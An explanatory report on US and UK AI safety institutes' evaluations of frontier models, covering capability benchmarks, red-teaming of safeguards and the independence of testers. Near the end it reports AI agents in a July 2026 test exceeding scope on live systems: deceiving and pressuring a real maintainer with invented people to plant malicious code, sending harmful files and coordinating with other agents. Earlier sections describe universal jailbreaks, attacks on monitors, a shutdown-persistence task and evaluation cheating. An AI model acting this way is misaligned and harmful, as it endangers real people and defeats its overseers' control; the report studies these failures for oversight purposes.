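US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The questions cover DNA and protein sequences, gene cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. US AISI compared the models' scores with those of people with doctoral-level expertise, who could use outside software for the sequence and cloning questions. It therefore gave the models similar help, a Python interpreter with packages for biological data.

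With these tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on the sequence questions, matched them on tables, and was clearly weaker on cloning, protocols and figures. The tools greatly improved its sequence score but had no clear effect on cloning, which had only 33 questions. o1 came close to the experts on sequences and matched them on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

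Multiple-choice questions may overstate a model's ability, because it can eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. To check this, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions for o1 without answer options. Scores generally fell, though many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a response from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found Sonnet's results alarming in both biology and safeguards. This seems too strong on biology, because Sonnet beat the experts in only one of five sets of questions, and the questions dealt with ordinary research. US AISI and UK AISI noted that the questions did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. In the later report on o1, US AISI was still uncertain how the model's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risk, and recommended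 human uplift studies in the laboratory.

UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings "at this time" for either model. The institutes gave no reason, but it was probably because the British tests came closer to dangerous subjects. A detailed account of how well a model handles the steps towards a weapon might show an attacker which model to use and for which steps. US AISI could publish freely because its benchmark was public and avoided openly harmful topics.

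### Hacking

US AISI ran Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The benchmark records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, a rough measure of difficulty. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

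On this set, the upgraded Sonnet was no better than the reference models, within the margin of error. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any reference model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three, and the last in only one.

The best reference models each solved 14 of the 40 challenges. Compared with each of them, o1 solved the same 14 and four more. Because all the models attempted the same challenges, comparing their results challenge by challenge is a better guide than the standard errors, which suggest that o1's lead could be noise. If two models were equally good and differed on four challenges, one or the other would solve all four by chance about one time in eight. The result therefore suggests a real advance but does not prove one.

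UK AISI used 47 challenges. It took 15 from a public competition, and its own staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately. Experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. The levels included "technical non-expert", meaning someone such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years of professional experience. Very few challenges were above apprentice level, and none matched what a state's hackers can do.

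The upgraded Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks, or 36 percent, and the first Sonnet solved four. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on the upgraded Sonnet's score is about 13 points. o1 scored 36 percent on the set, which by then had 13 tasks. The December report also gives 46 percent for o1 in its opening summary, but US AISI and UK AISI gave 36 percent in the shorter summary on NIST's website, so the 46 is almost certainly a mistake.

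Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Sonnet did slightly worse on them than on the public ones, possibly because its training data included some of the public tasks or their solutions. UK AISI had too few tasks to be sure.

UK AISI's staff also tried helping Sonnet with tasks that it had failed alone, since real attackers would work with the model. In one task, Sonnet found two of three weaknesses, but even with hints it made no progress on the central one. In another, staff gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still couldn't write a working attack. These trials are arguably more reassuring than the percentages, though they covered only three tasks.

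### Software and AI development

The institutes tested the models' programming ability partly because a model that can help build other AI systems could speed up the field. It could also help someone build a specialised system for causing harm.

US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program. In one task the program identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. US AISI gave the starting program a score of 0 percent and the best human result 100 percent, and placed the agent's result on that scale:

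score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

Scores below 0 were counted as 0, and scores above 100 as 100. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57 percent and its predecessor 46 percent, a difference US AISI did not consider statistically significant. Results varied widely between tasks. When the task was to make a language model run faster, for example, the older Sonnet averaged 47 percent and the upgraded one 10 percent. o1 averaged about the same as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet.

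UK AISI used groups of tasks that take a human expert between a few minutes and many hours. It adapted just over half of the groups from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Sonnet's clearest gain was in general reasoning, which covered tasks such as searching the web and interpreting data. Almost every attempt by every model failed on the longest machine-learning tasks.

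o1 did surprisingly badly in software engineering, where it scored 50 percent against Sonnet's 67 percent. Part of the gap comes from a group of tasks in which the model has to work with tools that may be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24 percent of its attempts at these, while o1-preview, an earlier model from the same company, managed 73 percent. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had made its new model so much worse at this kind of reasoning. The tool-calling faults in the checkpoint are a better explanation, and if so, the British score is partly a measure of an unfinished product. Without that group, the gap between o1 and Sonnet would shrink from 17 points to about 12.

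UK AISI's tests of o1 also included simple tasks related to human control. The agent had to make sure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the agent had been shut down, even if an adversary tried to prevent it. o1 succeeded in 11 percent of attempts, the upgraded Sonnet in 21 percent and o1-preview in 2 percent.

### Safeguards

Both institutes got round Sonnet's safeguards, mostly with public techniques or adaptations of them. When US AISI asked harmful questions without these techniques, 98 percent of the answers were of no use. With each of the four techniques for which it published a breakdown, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 on its five-point helpfulness scale. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

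US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Sonnet's weakness could still lead to harm, but how much also depended on what the model could do once it stopped refusing, and the capability tests had found it well short of experts in most areas. Developers can also limit misuse in ways that the institutes did not test, such as monitoring accounts. The two institutes returned to safeguards in 2025.

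### Why the numbers differ

Most of the American and British percentages measure different things. US AISI's 32.5 percent for Sonnet's hacking is an average over competition challenges that range from very easy to extremely hard. UK AISI's 90 percent and 36 percent each apply to a single level of difficulty. Each institute also wrote its own prompts and adjusted its own agents. UK AISI usually told the model very little, often just where to find the target.

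The changes within each institute are harder to explain away. In December both tested the upgraded Sonnet again as a reference model for o1. Its score since November had risen from 32.5 to 35 percent on US AISI's hacking challenges and from 36 to 46 percent on UK AISI's apprentice tasks, but had fallen from 57 to 49 percent on US AISI's machine-learning tasks. Anthropic had not released a new version in between, although the November figures came from a pre-release checkpoint. The institutes had changed their set-ups. US AISI, for example, now allowed ten attempts at each machine-learning task instead of five, and up to 100 messages instead of 60. UK AISI used one fewer apprentice task, so the ten-point rise amounts to six successes out of 13 instead of five out of 14, and many of the differences between models in these reports are no larger than that.

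The institutes also reached different conclusions about o1's hacking ability. US AISI found it ahead of every reference model, while UK AISI found it level with the best of them or slightly behind. Both could be right, because they used different tests. o1's lead in the US tests came mostly from cryptography puzzles, while the UK tests concentrated on finding and exploiting weaknesses, operating networks and handling operating systems.

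The institutes did not repeat each other's tests. If both had run the same 40 challenges with their own agents, readers could have seen how much a score depends on the tester. They came closest on safeguards, where US AISI reused some British material and reached a similar conclusion.

### The short testing window

Lack of time limited almost everything the institutes did. UK AISI tried only one type of agent for hacking and had no time to tailor it to either model. It did not probe o1 manually, and said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. In the Sonnet test, it attempted some software tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical failures as failures of the model. Both institutes also spent much less on running the models than it would cost to pay people for the same tasks, so a user who spent more might get better results.

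More time would not have helped every model equally. US AISI found that cutting Sonnet's limit in the hacking challenges from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably have added little. o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off, so a fixed limit on steps is more likely to hide some of what a model like it can do.

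Most of these problems push capability scores down, so a good score is strong evidence that a model can do something, while a poor score is weak evidence that it can't. For safeguards, a good result is the weaker evidence. A few weeks were enough to show that Sonnet's safeguards could fail, but if the testers hadn't broken them, it would have proved little about what thousands of users might manage over several months. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and get round its safeguards. They planned more extensive tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed.

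In both reports, the institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered only a few subjects, and judging the risk would also have required knowing things the institutes hadn't studied, such as who would use the model and how.

### What followed from the tests

There is no public evidence that the findings changed either release. The institutes' reports don't mention any delay, repair or new restriction. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet mentions the joint test in its introduction without giving the results, and again classifies the model at AI Safety Level 2. OpenAI also acknowledged the tests but left the results out of its system card. Either company may have made small, unannounced changes. But Anthropic released Sonnet after receiving the institutes' initial findings, and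 a last-minute repair is unlikely to have solved a problem that affected the whole industry.

The reports were also published too late to affect public debate about whether to release the models, because customers could already use both. Before publication, only the developers and the two governments could act on the findings.

US AISI and UK AISI ended their summary of the Sonnet test with a plan to expand their methods in further exercises, and they repeated that plan for o1. They continued to work together but do not appear to have published a third joint technical report of this kind.

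## The safeguard tests of 2025

In 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most of their attempts, but Anthropic reported no repairs before releasing the model. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic let the institutes attack their safeguards for months, fixed the weaknesses the institutes reported, and then had them attack the improved versions. Both companies described this work on 12 September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

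The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and two OpenAI systems, the GPT-5 model and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institutes continued testing after the launches, so only part of the testing took place before deployment.

### What the companies supplied

The systems had several layers of protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the ones meant to prevent biological misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a monitor, a second AI model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse and bans offenders. An ordinary user whose request fails can't easily tell which layer stopped it.

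OpenAI particularly needed these layers to work because it had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution.

The table shows what each company disclosed about the access it gave. "Both" means UK AISI and CAISI.

| What the company supplied | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Anthropic: Claude |
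|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Both | Both |
| Prototype safeguards | Both for ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI for GPT-5 | Both |
| Helpful-only versions | UK AISI | Both |
| Versions with some safeguards switched off | UK AISI | Both |
| Details of the safeguards' design | UK AISI | Both |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | UK AISI | Both |
| Signals from inside the safeguards | UK AISI: the monitors' written reasoning | Both: classifier scores in real time |
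| Records of known weaknesses | Not mentioned | Both |
| Suspension of account bans | UK AISI | Not mentioned |
| Repeated access | UK AISI from May to August, CAISI before and after the July launch | Both, over about a year |

The most unusual item is the monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning a monitor writes out before it reaches a verdict. It let UK AISI see why a monitor had blocked an answer or let it through. Anthropic's classifier scores were similarly useful because a score gives a tester more information than a simple refusal. OpenAI also built special configurations for UK AISI in response to earlier results, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

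CAISI may have received more from OpenAI than the table shows. OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions only in connection with UK AISI, but it did not say that CAISI went without them. Anthropic mostly wrote about "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its faults) without separating the two institutes, so one of them may have received less than the table shows. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies had also shared training data, but neither company's post mentions this.

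By OpenAI's account, the British government saw more of the company's safeguards than the US government did. OpenAI attributed this to a "longer-term collaboration" with UK AISI. The two institutes were also doing different work, because CAISI had begun to look for ordinary security flaws in the product. OpenAI's August system card for GPT-5 refers to a "newly signed, updated agreement" with CAISI, so at least one of the American agreements of 2024 had changed well before NIST announced the renegotiation in May 2026.

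The US government raised no public objection to Britain's role. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (25 September 2025) attributed the improvements to research and evaluations that CAISI did with UK AISI.

### What UK AISI found at OpenAI

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. It looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that override the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak matters more than an isolated failure because an attacker could use it at every step of a long project.

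The early tests used o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI mentioned both institutes in this passage but seems to credit UK AISI with the attacks. OpenAI reported on launch day that it had patched all seven and would give the testers the updated system for further testing, so customers apparently got the product before the testers had finished checking the repairs.

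UK AISI found several ways to overcome GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse, although OpenAI's monitor then flagged the content. One attack got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still working on a patch when it released the model. OpenAI argued that anybody developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account.

That is plausible, but UK AISI's work can't confirm it directly, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. OpenAI had separately checked its enforcement on ChatGPT Agent by sending two days of testers' traffic through the normal process, and its staff reviewed and banned every account that had been active. But testers in a hurry probably attract more attention than a patient criminal would.

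Between May and August, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. The reports covered faults in how OpenAI had configured the product, as well as attacks on the monitors. Some reports led OpenAI to change the software, others to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers.

Some later accounts exaggerate the outcome. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* claims that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. But the dozen reports covered ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5, and OpenAI's system card contradicts the claim that it had fixed everything. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could enable a novice to develop such weapons.

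Deeper access seems to have helped. FAR.AI, a research organisation that OpenAI also engaged, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses, each of which overcame some layers of safeguards but not all. In 80 hours on GPT-5, it found one possible way past the monitoring, but using it made the answers much worse. UK AISI found complete attacks on both systems. The comparison is imperfect because UK AISI had months and its own specialists in biological security, and OpenAI did not disclose how many hours UK AISI spent.

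According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many warnings while developing one.

OpenAI and UK AISI have continued to work this way, though they have not always completed the cycle. In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use for hacking and in six hours developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but it disclosed in the model's system card that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration fault. Without a retest, outsiders must rely on the developer's claim that a repair worked.

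### CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented finding concerned whether an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against an innocent user, whereas UK AISI was testing whether a malicious user could get forbidden help from it. The agent can work on websites where its user has logged in, so anyone who takes control of it could do serious damage.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it built a working demonstration that succeeded about half the time, which would be enough for an attacker with many potential victims. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts this figure is based on.

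CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That was impressively fast, and it helped that the problem was a specific software flaw, which engineers can often fix at once. By contrast, the biological safeguards needed months of work.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the product worked, but it attacked the released version. The flaws it found were probably present in a product that people were already using. If CAISI found them in July, when OpenAI dates the collaboration, customers were exposed to them for about two weeks at most. OpenAI does not say in its account whether anyone else found them in that time. The case supports giving testers access before launch, but it also shows why they should keep testing after release.

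### Anthropic's account

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, its system for detecting and blocking attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic kept sending them newer versions. During critical periods the teams were in daily contact.

Anthropic described several groups of weaknesses. It patched those that let testers bypass early classifiers entirely. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. This is probably the most consequential result of the exercise, since a new design may stop a whole family of attacks rather than just one. Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, found recently, to improve its defences when it published the post.

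The institutes also advised Anthropic on what evidence to require before relying on a safeguard, how to monitor models in use, and how to respond quickly when something fails. A company can also use that advice for later models.

Anthropic's account is harder to assess than OpenAI's. It gives no total number of findings, success rates or repair times, and does not identify which institute found what. OpenAI published at least some of these details, and readers can compare its system cards from launch with what it wrote in September. Anthropic's post shows that outside testing led to changes, but not how well Claude's safeguards worked afterwards.

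### What each side gained

The developers got expert testing that they would otherwise have had to buy, and that may not have been for sale. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year in public funding, and neither company mentioned paying for the work. The developers also benefited from what governments know about weapons and attackers, which is why the UK government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations. Anthropic still valued its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because they bring in many reports from a wide range of people, but it relied on specialists for subtler problems.

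In return, the companies gave up engineers' time and some secrecy. OpenAI had to do custom work to provide the access securely. A description of a company's safeguards would help attackers, so each additional person who has one adds risk.

The governments learned how commercial safeguards work and where they fail. The UK AI Security Institute gave this as one of its two purposes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, along with helping developers strengthen their systems. Because it works with several companies, it can also compare them with access that no developer has.

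By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. That is still not long for someone planning a serious crime, although most criminals lack the institute's skills.

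The institute also found large differences between systems, which it attributed mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. If so, free testing is most useful to companies that are prepared to spend money on repairs. It does little for a developer that won't cooperate or that receives the reports but doesn't fix the flaws.

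The announcements were also good publicity. CyberScoop noted that some experts were asking at the time whether the two governments were neglecting safety to help their industries compete with China. Both governments and both companies could point to the tests as evidence that safety work was continuing.

### Whether the testers were independent

The developers could have ended the institutes' access at any time, and the public learned the details of the institutes' findings from the developers' own posts. Officials nevertheless describe this kind of testing as independent. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, used the word when the centre announced its May 2026 agreements, according to MeriTalk.

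Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms whether they invite the testers or pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how this could distort the results. A tester who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and may soften a conclusion or avoid a damaging disclosure even if nobody makes a threat.

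Deep access makes this problem worse because it gives the institutes more to lose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, points out that many rigorous audits need more than the public product. Such access made the tests of 2025 so productive, but UK AISI can't read a monitor's reasoning unless OpenAI provides it.

OpenAI also influenced what the testers looked for. It supplied the harmful queries for the ChatGPT Agent tests, and its policies defined biological misuse. UK AISI could therefore show that the safeguards failed to enforce OpenAI's rules, but this test would not have revealed whether the rules left out something dangerous.

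The way the results were published is harder to defend. UK AISI and CAISI each published a short statement and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The companies chose which examples to include, and UK AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's safeguards is public only in OpenAI's words. Journalists had no official technical report to check against. CyberScoop, for example, reported that OpenAI's engineers had initially dismissed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, although OpenAI attributed the initial doubts to CAISI.

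A tester doesn't need to be independent to find a real flaw, because the developer can repeat the attack and see that it works. The seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent would be just as real if an OpenAI employee had found them. Independence matters much more when a tester reports that safeguards are strong or that it found nothing, since nobody outside can check this without similar access. Doubts about the testers' independence therefore give little reason to question the list of repairs, but they are a good reason to be cautious about the claim that OpenAI's safeguards became "substantially" stronger. UK AISI linked to that claim without disputing it, so it presumably accepted the wording.

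The institutes are also more independent than a firm hired by the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) associates independence with a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. UK AISI does not depend on the companies for income, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does depend on agreements with them for access. Personal ties are harder to judge. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Experience like hers makes the institute better at the work, but it also means that some testers are examining former colleagues' products.

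The companies also published some unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed the unpatched attack on GPT-5 and, later, UK AISI's failure to verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. UK AISI reported that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. That was a harsh finding, but because it applied to every company, it is unlikely to lead any one of them to withdraw the institute's access. These disclosures don't rule out pressure on the testers, because outsiders can't see what the companies or the institutes chose to omit.

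The need to keep details from attackers explains some of the omissions. But the institutes could have published, without describing any attacks, the number of serious flaws, how long each took to repair and how many remained unfixed. In 2024 they had published figures on how often Sonnet's safeguards failed.

Better contracts could help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access when the evaluator starts to find something worrying. It also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. Contracts would also need to specify who may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that by November, disputes over publication were already threatening the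 evaluators' independence.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the government to stop relying on companies' consent. Its *Safety first?*, published in May 2024, argued that the voluntary approach did not give adequate assurance that systems were safe, and called for legal powers. The institute repeated the call in July 2026, this time for a regulator that could compel companies to provide models and set conditions for their release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The following month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

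A law could give testers the right to access a model and publish their findings, which would answer most of the objection. It would be less likely to produce the weekly meetings and custom-built test versions of 2025, because a company that resents an inspection can comply with the law without volunteering anything more. The best arrangement might be a legal minimum of access and publication, plus voluntary cooperation.

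## Britain's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models, April to July 2026

Most public information about the 2025 safeguard tests came from the companies, but in April 2026 UK AISI published its own results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release that model to the public because it feared attackers could use it to find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. In July the institute tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and some of the AI agents in that test took action against real people on the open internet.

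### Who received Mythos Preview, and which version

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to the New York Times report in The Star. The report names seven other countries with similar institutes, including Canada, France and Japan. It does not mention whether any of them asked Anthropic for the model, so Anthropic may have refused them or may have gone to the foreign testers it knew best.

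Opinions differed at the time on how dangerous Mythos Preview was. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that UK AISI was well placed to judge because the institute had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023 and could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms.

UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. It did not say when it had received the model or whether Anthropic had supplied a helpful-only version. It probably had the model before 7 April, since it normally allows more than six days even for an automated first pass. As in the earlier tests, Anthropic could have refused access.

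UK AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing. That is accurate in that the public could not use the model, but Anthropic was already supplying it to organisations in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version, which Glasswing participants received. UK AISI also tested two versions, one for its April results and a newer one for results it published in May. If these are the same two, as seems likely, the institute's first published scores were for a weaker model than the one companies were already using.

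### The Last Ones

UK AISI began with individual hacking challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete those the institute grades as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. To test models on this kind of attack, UK AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This requires surveying the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

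*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones to score partial progress. The model works as an agent with a standard set of security tools. In the Mythos test, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so when the record of a run gets too long, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

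Small differences in reliability have large effects in a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, which they certainly aren't, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time to finish 30 percent of its runs, and about 98 percent of the time to finish 60 percent.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The table adds results from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Cooling Tower, the institute's other range, simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

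| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | None |

The first checkpoint failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the office-computer part of the network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

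The ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no human defenders, few of the defensive tools that companies normally run, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended business networks that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money might get further.

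### What ten runs can show

The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first, but each had only ten runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, shows that chance alone could easily produce a difference this large.

Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good. They made 20 runs between them, and nine of those were complete. Any set of nine runs out of the 20 would then have been equally likely to be the complete ones. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(20, 9) = 167,960 such sets. The number of sets that give the later checkpoint exactly k of the nine successes is

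C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k)

Nine successes can't divide evenly, so the closest splits are 5 to 4 and 4 to 5, which together account for 105,840 of the sets. The other 62,120 are at least as uneven as the actual result of 6 to 3. The two-sided p-value is therefore

p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

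This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten runs, and 26 to 88 percent for six in ten. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, the institute would need roughly 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens a run, those runs could use five billion tokens per checkpoint.

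The later checkpoint also completed the Cooling Tower range three times, which is further evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. UK AISI did not publish how many attempts the first checkpoint had at that range. If it was also ten, the difference between zero and three completions has a p-value of about 0.21 on its own, or about 0.07 when the results from both ranges are combined. UK AISI was probably right that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but the evidence is weaker than the doubled score suggests.

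The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each finished three runs, which fits Epoch AI's view that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability but does not prove that they were equal. More runs would only make the estimate for this one simulated network more precise. Testers need more ranges to learn how a model does on other networks, and in May the institute had two.

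A model that finishes 30 percent of its runs has a 97 percent chance of finishing at least one of ten, so an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed with either checkpoint. The difference between their completion rates matters more against a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

By May, UK AISI's set of individual hacking challenges was becoming too easy. Even with a tight limit on tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The institute had announced in April that it would build harder ranges with active defences. In late July, its security staff noticed something odd while it was comparing a new range with an existing one.

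### The runs of 25 to 28 July

UK AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. Of these runs, 43 used Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had already been released, so this was not pre-deployment testing, but the institute tested them in a different setup from the one customers used. It had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

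In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took unsanctioned actions on live systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project used by the public on the code-sharing site GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people. One publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

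None of the serious attempts succeeded, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Deviant Machines* (2026) attributes this to the maintainer and the cautious member of the public. The institute conceded that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them. According to Scientific American, the institute called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

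Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 percent). Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that difference, but it assumes that runs are independent, and these weren't, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Mythos 5 may well be more likely to take such actions, but these runs are poor evidence of how much more likely.

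The institute discovered this activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

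### How much of it was the testers' fault

UK AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems but not from the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, was most surprised by this lack of any network restriction. Because the classifiers were also switched off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents had attacked real targets.

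UK AISI said that testers across the field commonly gave models tools and internet access, because a model without them may look less capable than it is. It accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It had also had a warning on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, when it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

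In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI had not thought that necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

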